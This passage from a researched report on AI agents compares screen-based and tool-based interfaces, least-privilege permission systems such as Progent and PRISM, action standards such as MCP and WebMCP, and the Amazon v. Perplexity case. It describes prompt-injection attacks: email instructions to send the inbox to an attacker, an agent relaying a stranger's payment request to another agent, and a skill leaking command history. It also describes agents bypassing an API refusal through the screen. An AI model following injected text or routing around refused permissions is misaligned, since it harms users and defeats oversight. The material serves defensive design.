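Two tasks show why the results varied so much. When asked to draw a four-page diagram with labelled shapes and connecting lines, the command-line agents created it directly, while the GUI agents ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished. When asked to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity, the GUI agents used the visible menus, but the command-line agents had no reliable way to create the labels.

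The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the checking program tested. Zhou and colleagues had Codex, running GPT-5.5, add and repair commands until every condition was covered. GPT-5.5's success rate then rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, well above the best GUI result. Because the repairs were based on the test's own checks, this result is an upper limit on what better coverage might achieve, and a developer could not expect the same gain on new tasks.

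Full coverage did not improve results on every type of task. With the repaired commands, success on spreadsheet tasks fell from 47.2% to 41.7%. Success on web tasks stayed at 35.3%, compared with 88.2% for the best GUI agent. An agent still has to choose the right commands and combine them correctly.

### Newer models and equal functions

Early GUI agents were so inaccurate that almost any direct access to the application helped. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) tested models on software engineering tasks inside a code editor. Using only the mouse and keyboard, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 10.2%. When it could also open and edit files and run commands directly, it scored 46.8%. The agents misread the screen, typed text into the search bar instead of the file, and repeated clicks that had not worked.

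In November 2026 the same two researchers published a test with newer models, *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. They entered a GUI agent in four competitions that involved finding a way through a simulated building, following a guide's directions, marking parts of a 3D scan and tracking objects in a video. On some of the tasks, they compared the agent with a version that used the same Gemini model but called the same operations through a text API.

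Nearly all of the difference between the API and GUI versions disappeared when they had equal functions. The API version led by 4.0 points on following a guide and by 1.2 on video, while the GUI version led by 1.3 points on the simulated building and by 1.4 on the 3D scan.

This is the cleanest of the comparisons, but the software made the screen-based version's task easier. The researchers built it for the agent to use, so it probably had fewer hidden menus and unexpected pop-ups than an ordinary business application. Most of the difficulty was also in interpreting images, which both versions had to do.

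Aggarwal and Welleck cite two other results to support their view that the interfaces are converging. A later version of *Programming with Pixels* found that the gap narrowed across generations of Claude. ApprenticeBench, from the company NeoCognition, found that the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen. Aggarwal and Welleck quote no figures for either, so it is hard to judge how far the trend has gone or which applications it covers.

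Differences in tool coverage, tasks and models explain the conflicting results. Tools do badly when they lack functions the task needs, as in MCPWorld and in Zhou's original test. They do very well on bulk operations, and helped most when models could barely use a mouse. With the same functions available either way, a recent model and a task of moderate length, a developer should expect little difference in success.

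### Tool design

The design of an interface can matter more than whether it uses a screen or an API. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) kept the model and 55 desktop tasks the same but changed the interface through which the model issued its actions. The average score fell from 81.6 to 28.9. The second interface required screen coordinates to be whole numbers, and some of the model's actions broke that rule. The comparison used one model, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, and another might have followed the rule. But the 53-point drop is larger than any gap reported above between screen and tools for the same model, so a developer should look for formatting errors before blaming the model.

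Combining several steps into one named action can also help, even when it gives the agent no new abilities. In the 2025 study, Aggarwal and Welleck wrote calls for common jobs, such as showing a live preview of a web page. Each call carried out a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes that the agent could already perform. The agent's score rose from 48.1% to 79.5% on a test of copying web designs, but only from 15% to 19% on fixing real software bugs, probably because finding the right button wasn't the main difficulty in those tasks.

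Good tools also help the agent notice its mistakes. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) describes a system that generates tools for existing applications. The system verifies each operation, supplies separate commands for reading the current state, and returns errors that the agent can act on. In the calendar example, the agent could read the meeting back after moving it, and an error such as "no event m482; search by title or date" would give the agent a next step.

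As models improve, developers may have less need to simplify the tools they give them. Gu and colleagues gave their agents convenient tools for searching files and querying databases in place of raw commands. The tools helped the weaker models succeed more often and at lower cost, but didn't consistently help the stronger ones.

### Agents that use both

A hybrid agent can call a tool when a suitable one exists and use the screen for everything else. In MCPWorld, the hybrid agent had the highest overall success rate and did especially well on long tasks. But current models do not always choose well between the two methods.

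*ToolCUA* (2026) trained a small model to choose between using the screen and calling a tool. On OSWorld-MCP, a benchmark of desktop tasks in which 238 of the 333 feasible tasks are better suited to tools, it succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the much larger general model Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also needed the fewest steps of any model tested. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that simply adding tools to a GUI agent can make it worse, and examines whether rewarding an agent for successful tasks can teach it to switch from the screen to a tool it already has.

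Developers who cannot train a model can make some of its choices between the API and the screen in advance. For example, they could send every calendar change through the API and let the agent use the on-screen calendar only when the API returns a "not supported" error. The model then has one less decision to make, but someone has to know which tasks the API handles well.

Another option is to give the agent an API instead of the screen. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accounting program that normally produces a report through several menus. A wrapper could offer the agent one function that takes a start date and an end date, and use ordinary software to click through the menus. This is simpler for the agent, but the wrapper may break when the menus change.

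### Which advantages last as GUI agents improve?

Supporters of structured interfaces claim that they raise an agent's success rate and, separately, that they make its actions easier to restrict and check. The first claim depends on weaknesses that better models can overcome. In the original study of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on real desktop software, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. In August 2026, Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.0, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* reported 73% for its own agent on a new version whose tasks take skilled people more than an hour. Simular labels this a partial score, so it may include credit for unfinished tasks, but progress has clearly been fast.

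Speed and cost will probably favour structured interfaces for longer. Even an agent that never misclicks needs many screenshots to change 300 calendar entries, while a program can change them in a loop. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compared the two approaches on one administrative website. The GUI agent took 53 steps and used 551,000 tokens (the units of text or image data a model processes), while the API agent made eight calls and used 12,000 tokens. This was a single test, and Reflex sells software that generates such APIs, so the factor of 45 is not a general estimate. The difference was much smaller in Zhou's comparison, where GPT-5.4 took 456 seconds per task through the screen and 254 through commands.

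The second claim depends less on the model's ability. A service that receives a typed request can identify the caller, compare the amount with a limit and record exactly what the agent requested. Even if a GUI agent clicks perfectly, a program checking its actions still has to infer what each click means.

GUI agents can have some of the same controls if a browser extension such as ceLLMate checks their requests, but writing and updating the extension's site maps involves much of the same work as building a connector.

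None of these comparisons counted how many harmful actions each interface allowed, so the second claim is based more on how the interfaces work than on measured safety. It also depends on the tools being narrow. A tool that runs any database query has a typed argument, but that argument can be a command to delete everything, so the developer still has to limit what each action can do.

If an API rejects a refund above $200, a hybrid agent may try to issue it through the website instead. Zhu and Cai recommend applying the same policy to both routes, since the agent could otherwise use the screen to get around the API's controls. Developers should therefore let the agent fall back on the screen only when the API lacks a function, not when it has denied permission.

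### Moving parts of the task into ordinary code

A developer can go further and take some of the work away from the model. *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, by Sharma and Hegde, describes doing this at Salesforce, where they wanted an agent to reduce unused computing capacity. Across the company's systems, 86% of containers were using less than 20% of the processor capacity they had requested.

The agent had to find the setting that controlled each service and propose a better value. This was difficult even for engineers, because several files could give different values and a setting for one region could override a general one. The developers first added instructions to the prompt for each new exception, but the agent still failed on unfamiliar arrangements. Even after they divided the job among several agents, including reviewers, the same inputs could produce different plans.

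One solution is to split the work by type. An agent reads the files and describes the settings in a structured format. An ordinary program called a solver calculates the best values, and another agent writes the changes. Compilers, validation scripts and other automatic checks then test the result.

The solver uses integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of whole-number choices under fixed constraints. It balances unused capacity against the complexity of the settings. A simplified version could minimise

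**wasted processors + *k* × number of regional exceptions**

where *k* is the number of wasted processors that the company would accept to avoid one exception. Suppose a service runs in ten regions, of which eight need two processors and two need four. Giving every region four processors wastes 8 × 2 = 16. Setting the general value to two and making two exceptions wastes none, but adds 2*k* to the total. If *k* is 3, the totals are 16 and 6, so the exceptions are better. They remain better until *k* reaches 8.

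A language model might choose either arrangement on different runs, while the solver always returns the same answer for the same input. But that answer can still be wrong. If the first agent overlooks a region that needs six processors, the solver will find the best answer to a problem that omits that region. The automatic checks may not catch the error, because a setting that is too low can still be valid.

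Sharma and Hegde report that reliability improved dramatically but give no figures, so their account is better evidence that the design helps than of how much it helps. Their rule is still sensible. If a task can be written as an algorithm and tested, it probably should not be left to the model. In the calendar example, the model is useful for working out which meeting the user means by "the one with Priya", but ordinary code should convert the time zones and check for clashes.

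### The cost of connectors

Every connector takes time to build, test and update. Companies often keep old versions of their APIs working for a while, so a connector can last through several redesigns of the application's interface. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider API agents easier to maintain. That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because a capable GUI agent may find a button that has moved, whereas someone has to repair a connector when the company withdraws the old API.

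Whether a connector is worth building depends largely on how often the agent will use it. Suppose a hypothetical connector costs $6,000 to build and $300 a month to maintain, and saves $1.50 per task in computing and error-correction costs. At 1,000 tasks a month, it saves $1,500, or $1,200 after maintenance, and pays for itself in five months. At 200 tasks a month, the savings only cover the maintenance, so the company never recovers the $6,000.

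Coding agents should reduce this work, since they can write much of the connector. Codex did so in Zhou's experiment, though it had a precise list of the functions the tests required. An ordinary developer has to work out what users will need. The researchers regard building and validating enough commands as the main obstacle to using this approach widely.

Connecting an agent to many applications creates a different problem, because the model usually has to read a description of each tool before choosing one. If a company connects 20 applications with 15 tools each, and each description takes 200 tokens, the descriptions take 60,000 tokens, five times what the API agent used in Reflex's whole test. Sharma and Hegde found that extra instructions and tool descriptions compete for the model's attention, and that reducing them improved reliability. They keep some instructions out of the prompt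 until a task requires them and give specialised work to separate agents.

The MCPWorld results are less clear on this point. Yan and colleagues write that adding tools reduced success on tasks of five to ten steps, and suggest that the long descriptions distracted the model. But their table shows success on these tasks rising from 72.3% to 74.7%.

The last drawback is that integration makes an agent less general. An agent with tools for reviewing code changes cannot debug a program unless somebody adds tools for that. This suits a refund agent, because the company does not want it to do anything else, but it would seriously limit a personal assistant, whose users will keep asking for things the developer did not expect. A company could start by having such an assistant operate applications through the screen, record which tasks come up most often, and build connectors for those first.

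## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be drawn?

A connector can offer an agent few actions and still give it far more access than its task requires. An email connector with only "read" and "send" lets an agent open every message in the mailbox and write to anyone. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) applied the rule to users as well as programs, saying both should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

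### Why organisations settled for roles

Most organisations give out permissions by role. Everyone in the finance department might have the same access to invoices, payments and customer records, whether or not their current task involves all three. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) calls this a compromise, because changing an employee's access for every task would take too much time and coordination.

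Companies often give agents fixed credentials for everything the role might need. Noyan argues that this is no longer necessary, because an agent's task arrives as text and a program can read it and work out the required permissions almost at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to the agent's lasting identity.

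Anyone who deceives an agent can use every permission it holds, including those its task does not require. Unneeded permissions also make accidents worse, as in the PocketOS deletion.

### One invoice, five limits

If a user asks an assistant to forward one supplier's invoice to the company's accountant, the assistant needs to read only one message and write to one address. Email permissions are much broader than that. Nango, which makes software for connecting applications, lists a common Gmail permission that lets an app read, send and permanently delete all of a user's mail. Google advises developers to request the narrowest permission possible, but even the narrower permissions for viewing and sending messages would together let the assistant read the whole mailbox and write to anyone.

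Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish five levels at which a developer can limit an agent. The table applies them to the invoice.

| Level | Limit for this task | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools it sees | Search, read and forward | Delete mail or change settings |
| When it may call them | One message read, one forwarded, then nothing | Forward a second message or carry on after the task |
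| Arguments | This invoice, to the accountant's address | Open other messages or write to anybody else |
| Data it gets back | Sender, subject and date from the search | See the text of other messages in the results |
| What it passes on | A helper agent may only read this invoice | Let the helper pay the invoice |

Limiting only which tools an assistant has leaves the most serious risk, because an assistant that can forward mail can forward any message to an attacker. Limiting the arguments those tools accept removes that risk. If the forwarding tool accepts a message's identifier, the developer can also leave out the reading tool. The model then never sees the body of the invoice, so an instruction hidden there cannot influence it, though one in the subject line still could.

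The last row matters when several agents share a job. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that has permission only to summarise invoices. It reads an email requesting payment and passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning its own read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify who sent the request but can't detect that it originated in a stranger's email.

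Ordinary permissions cannot express most of these limits. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a permission such as "read files" does not specify the purpose, the relevant documents, the number of calls or an expiry when the task ends. Developers therefore need extra software between the agent and the service.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe such software. A policy in Progent is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary code compares every tool call with it. In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests:

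1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first policy, which allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The agent finds the email, in which Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to Slack, a workplace chat service.
3. The policy model proposes adding tools for reading recent mail and posting to Slack. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines that the new policy allows more than the old one, so somebody has to approve it.
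4. The agent looks up the correct Slack account. The policy model restricts posting to that account, and this change takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.
5. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to send the inbox to an attacker. Even if it deceives the policy model, permission to send email would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect without approval only when

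**A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)**

Permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, however badly the model behaves.

The weak point is the policy, because the code enforces a wrong policy as strictly as a right one. If the user says "send the invoice to Sam" and knows two people called Sam, the policy may name the wrong one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous tasks and mistaken approvals can give an agent too much access. An attacker may also influence the task description. If a company turns each customer's message into an agent's task, a customer can write a message that appears to require access to other accounts. Noyan warns that a program that predicts permissions from a task description will grant too many permissions if the description has been manipulated.

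In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) reduce this risk by checking where each value came from. In the invoice task, the accountant's address would have to come from the user's request. The agent could not use an address from the invoice text, even if the model proposed it. Permissions also expire, and an agent can pass on only permissions narrower than its own.

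In preliminary tests on recorded events, the system accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-sensitive events. When the researchers removed the distinction between sources, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They have not yet measured the delay or tested attackers who adapt to the system, and the method still depends on the user's request being genuine and clear.

Limits have to cover every route to the same effect, as with an API and a screen. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the scope of the automatic check. For example, an agent may be able to edit a file to get the same result as a refused command. A sandbox can close some of these routes.

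### When the right permissions are known

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested the enforcement of permissions separately from how to choose them. Hagverdiyev recorded each tool call that a model requested after reading an attack, then submitted the same call under broad and narrow permissions. Across five model configurations, the harmful action ran in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid cases under broad permissions and in none under narrow ones.

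The attack deceived the model equally often in both conditions, so the entire difference came from the permissions. But the researcher supplied the correct permissions for each task, so the zero result shows that enforcement works once somebody has done the harder job of working out what a task needs.

### Predicting permissions from the task

Noyan's evaluation used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15. Permissions were weighted by danger, from one point for the least dangerous to three for the most, and the whole list totalled 31 points. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

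| Limits applied | Exposure removed, compared with all 15 permissions | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role and task | 84.4% | 23% |

Limits by task removed three times as much exposure as limits by role, but they would have interrupted or stopped nearly a quarter of legitimate tasks. If each interruption takes $4 of a person's working time, as in the earlier refund example, the average task costs $0.92 more. The exposure figure also counts needed permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

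Stricter limits would gain little, because with task limits alone agents kept about 4.9 of the 31 points on average, and only 0.53 of those were unnecessary. Wrong refusals are the bigger problem. Noyan decided in advance that a deployable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and reach a precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, left only 11% of tasks short at its main setting but granted about twice as much unnecessary access.

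Noyan did not time the two models side by side. Published figures suggest that the small one takes up to several hundred milliseconds and that Claude Haiku takes 0.6 to 1 second to start answering, which is a minor delay if it happens once per task. None of the 600 tasks had a manipulated description, so the evaluation does not show how either model would handle one.

Noyan also tried banning pairs of permissions that may be harmless alone but together let an agent leak data, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites. When the system checked all of a role's permissions against these bans before the task started, it blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data department. Only one of the 57 needed both permissions in the pair that blocked it. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use the second permission in a pair should therefore have allowed the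 other 56, although Noyan has not tested this.

### Finding unnecessary tools by removing them

*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments instead of labels to determine which tools an agent needs. It runs the agent's tasks repeatedly in a sandbox, removes some of the tools each time and records whether the agent still succeeds. One agent had 47 tools and a recurring job of finding a failed software release in the logs and filing a bug report. Without the tool for reading files from cloud storage, its success rate fell from 93% to 5%. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of its runs, because the agent could read a copy of the logs another way. A developer who judged by past use would have kept the command line, a dangerous tool that the job did not require.

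The system then groups similar tasks into roles and chooses a small set of tools for each. These roles are much narrower than job titles. A separate model uses each new task's description to assign it to a role. If its confidence is low, the agent gets only the tools shared by the two most likely roles, and the user decides about the rest.

Luo and colleagues measure reach by imagining that an attacker controls the output of one permitted tool, which can feed into other tools. They use the worst starting point for each role:

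**reach = high-risk tools the attacker can get to / all high-risk tools**

They tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three benchmarks and compared it with full access and with Progent, whose rules they wrote by hand. The last row comes from 486 prompt injection cases in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks.

| Measure | Full access | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available per role or session | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
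| Task success | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Reach | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |
| Injection cases in which a high-risk action ran | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

PRISM removed 78.3% of the tools, and task success fell by 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. It prompted the user for permission in 6.8% of sessions. Preparing the roles took about 13 minutes with 32 sandboxes running at once. Because the system sets permissions before a session starts, it should add little delay to each action.

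These results are better than Noyan's, but the two studies measured different things. An agent that loses a tool in PRISM can often finish another way, whereas Noyan counted a task as short of permissions if it lost any labelled one. PRISM's experiments also used simulations and 2024 models such as GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues warn that real tools return more varied data, so a tool that seems unnecessary in testing may be needed in practice. If a company's work changes and nobody updates the roles, more tasks will fail and users will see more requests.

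PRISM also limits which tools an agent can use, but not the arguments it passes to them. In the invoice example, it could take away the delete tool, but an assistant with the forwarding tool could still send mail to anyone. Most of the remaining 6.1% of cases involved tasks that needed permission to change something. PRISM would therefore work well with a system like Progent, which could restrict how the agent uses the tools PRISM selects.

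Researchers can also find excess access in skills, the packages of instructions and code that users install to extend an agent, by removing an action and checking whether the task still succeeds. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 6,590 of 68,312 published skills (9.6%) contained actions beyond what the user's task permitted or required. One skill for charting a user's working hours also sent its report and the computer's command history to an outside Telegram account.

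The system makes such actions available only when the task calls for them. In tests, this cut excess actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task. A permanent ban on uploading would be a poor substitute, because a skill that uploads a report may do exactly what one user wants but violate another's trust.

### Results under prompt injection

In their own tests of Progent, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write and update the policies. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

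Luo's figure of 20.5% for Progent does not contradict the 1.0%. Luo and colleagues used different models and handwritten rules. They also counted any case in which a high-risk action ran, while Shi and colleagues counted only attacks that achieved the attacker's goal.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a hostile tool result could lead Progent to loosen its own policy. The solver now ensures that this cannot happen without approval. But in the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates are therefore evidence that GPT-4o wrote good policies, but provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

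Only 6% of policy updates were expansions. If an agent makes five updates per task, its user would see about one request every three tasks, which is few enough to read carefully. But Anthropic's paid testers let most dangerous commands through, so an ordinary user would probably not match the perfect result.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an agent's work between two models. The model with the permissions receives only a placeholder, such as "email 7", in place of untrusted text. A second model, with few or no permissions, reads the text itself. The system alerts the user if the agent is about to use untrusted text in a privileged action or follow it as an instruction.

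This design reduced the share of tasks with a successful attack to zero on both benchmarks. It was also expensive:

- **Lost work.** Task success fell from 81% to 62% on AgentDojo and from 89% to 68% on a set of command-line tasks. In about three-quarters of the failures that the researchers analysed, the model mishandled untrusted data, for instance by misusing placeholders, so newer models may lose less.
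- **User burden.** AgentDojo users would see 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 if they approved every tool call.
- **Delay.** Average running time rose by 63% on AgentDojo, from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds, and by 215% on the command-line tasks.

The zero also depends on users, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the system raised an alert. They report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted text reaches a privileged action, even if the action is harmless. Forwarding the supplier's invoice would trigger an alert unless the user had marked the supplier as trusted. With more than one alert per task, many people would start approving alerts without reading them.

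For routine office work, Progent's trade-off looks better. The two-model design makes more sense where one successful attack would be very damaging and reviewers have time to investigate the alerts.

### Training models to use less authority

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 tasks, with a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for using more authority than the task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts in which the model succeeded without using excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%.

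Most of that gain came from completing more tasks. Overall success rose from about 69% to 99%, while successful attempts that used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79% of all attempts. The researchers also chose the best of three training runs, which scored 97.6% on a smaller test, while the other two each scored about 86%.

The improvement carried over poorly to ToolPrivBench, an outside test of whether a model chooses a more powerful tool when a weaker one is enough. With the ordinary prompt, the trained model made the excessive choice 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the original model. When the prompt explained the need for restraint, the rates were 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the original. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, reduced the trained model's rate with the ordinary prompt to 38.05%. The model seems to learn restraint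 mainly in situations that resemble its training.

Tu and Tu recommend using this training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, since it cannot guarantee that a model will stay within its limits. It could still make strict permissions less disruptive. An assistant that tries only to forward the invoice will be refused less often and send its user fewer requests than one that first tries to search the whole mailbox.

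## Who decides which applications an agent may use?

A user can permit an agent to read one invoice, but the agent still needs access to the application that stores it. An integration normally needs the consent of the company that runs the application, because that company controls the API. A GUI agent can often start without this consent, since it uses the same pages and buttons as the user. The company can still try to detect and block it, as Amazon has done with several shopping agents.

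Companies' consent affects which tasks agents can do dependably. Companies have reason to build connectors for actions that bring in money or that paying customers demand. A restaurant gains from a tool for booking a table, but a subscription service gains little from one for cancelling, and a shop gains nothing from one that compares its prices with a rival's. People who want help with cancellations and comparisons may have to rely for longer on agents that click through pages.

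### How applications declare their actions

Anthropic released the **Model Context Protocol (MCP)**, the standard behind the tools in MCPWorld, in November 2024. An MCP server sends the agent a list of typed tools it can call. Anyone can write a server for an application that has an API, so a calendar's server may come from the calendar company or from a stranger. The calendar company still controls access because it issues the credential. The user typically logs in and approves the agent's access, and either the user or the company can cancel it later. In December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers, though many may have few users.

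**App Intents**, Apple's framework for its own devices, lets developers write actions into their apps that Siri, Spotlight search and the Shortcuts app can then offer. **AppFunctions**, which Google introduced with Android 16 in 2025, is a similar framework for Android phones. To call another app's functions, an assistant needs a permission that Android reserves for trusted apps, and the app offering a function can switch it off at any time. Apple and Google, which also make their own assistants, therefore help decide which agents can use these actions, whereas no company has that role in MCP.

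**WebMCP** is a proposed way for websites to offer tools to agents. According to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, a page registers its functions as tools with the browser, and an agent requests the list from the browser. When the agent calls a tool, the browser runs the page's own code in the user's logged-in session. The page can withdraw the tool at any time. In a demonstration in Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, an agent books a consultation for Tuesday at 2 pm. With WebMCP, the agent chooses among three tools instead of having to interpret more than 40 page elements. The booking tool requires a date, a time, a name and an email address.

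Google Chrome Labs also presents WebMCP as more secure than reading the page. The claim is only partly convincing, because the site writes the tool descriptions and a hostile site could hide an instruction in one. The site also decides which tools are labelled read-only, so a browser should still show its own confirmation before a payment, even if the tool has that label.

| System | Who defines the actions | Who grants access | Who can withdraw it | Where it works |
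|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | The application's owner or an outside developer | The user and the application's owner | Either of them | Most major agents |
| App Intents | The app's developer | Apple, and the user who installs the app | The developer, Apple or the user | Apple devices |
| AppFunctions | The app's developer | Android, and the user who installs the app | The developer, Google or the user | Android 16 and later |
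| WebMCP | The website | The browser and its user | The website or the browser's maker | Trials in Chrome and Edge; ChatGPT's browser |

WebMCP is the least settled of the four. Nabors (2026) explains in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* that it is a draft from a community group at W3C, the web's main standards body, and is not on W3C's standards track. The group removed two functions in March, replaced another within weeks and then moved the API to a different part of the browser's programming interface. These changes have forced early adopters to keep rewriting their code.

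Large companies are adopting WebMCP anyway. Southern reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare are putting it into live products (*WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, 2026). In September, Nabors criticised Microsoft, which helped to write the draft, for hiding it behind a setting in Edge. By 2 December, Microsoft was inviting websites to register for a public trial (*Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP*, 2026).

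### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The browser runs on the user's computer and can work inside the user's Amazon account.

On 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter accusing it of deliberately hiding the agent from Amazon's detection. Amazon also complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details, and that Comet offered a worse shopping experience, for example by not letting customers add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

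On 9 March 2026, a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the customers' permission did not change that, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this decision let a platform revoke an outside company's access even when users had willingly shared their passwords. The order never took effect because the appeals court suspended it, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

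The Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order on 4 August. Rijo (2026) sets out the argument in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one gaining access. Perplexity did not gain access either, because its servers only received screenshots and sent back instructions. The user accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser contacted them.

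The judges kept the ruling narrow, stating, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

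Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the judges left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depends on how Comet's browser and Perplexity's servers divide the work, so new evidence about that could change the outcome.

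### The site's claim and the user's claim

Amazon argues that a company offering to buy from other businesses for customers should identify itself and accept a refusal from those businesses. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. Perplexity compared its agent to the Safari browser, which fills in an address and card number at checkout.

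Neither comparison fits well. A delivery app deals with the restaurant as a separate business, whereas Comet works inside an account the customer already has. But Safari can fill in an address without sending pictures of a private account page to an outside company. A shop has a reasonable interest in knowing when an agent is using a customer's account, since it may get the complaint if an order goes wrong or the customer's data leaks.

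Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also said that outside agents often show wrong prices and delivery estimates, according to EMARKETER. If so, Amazon could fix much of the problem by giving agents a tool that returns accurate prices and estimates. Jassy expects Amazon to work with outside agents eventually.

Amazon has a commercial reason to wait. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue last year at $68 billion, around 10% of its total revenue. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product is unlikely to be influenced by sponsored listings. The security concerns may still be valid, but Amazon would have a reason to block even a perfectly safe agent.

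The digital-rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, argues that users operate the tool and Perplexity itself does not access Amazon. On this view, a customer who may compare 40 kettles by hand may also use software to do it. The judges had some sympathy for this position, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent.

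Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says in McCarthy's article that the ruling may move the legal risk to users, because Amazon could still bring claims against them. If every site sets its own conditions, people could break a contract without realising it. Goldman adds that site owners need legal power to keep out hostile traffic, but tend to claim more of it than they need.

The site's strongest claim is that it should be told when software is acting for a customer. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so its maker has a reason not to disclose it. A site that wants agents to identify themselves honestly would have to offer something in return, such as letting identified agents search freely while the customer confirms each payment. Without such an exchange, agent makers will keep trying to disguise their agents as ordinary browsers, and sites will keep trying to detect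 them.

### Why it matters where an agent runs

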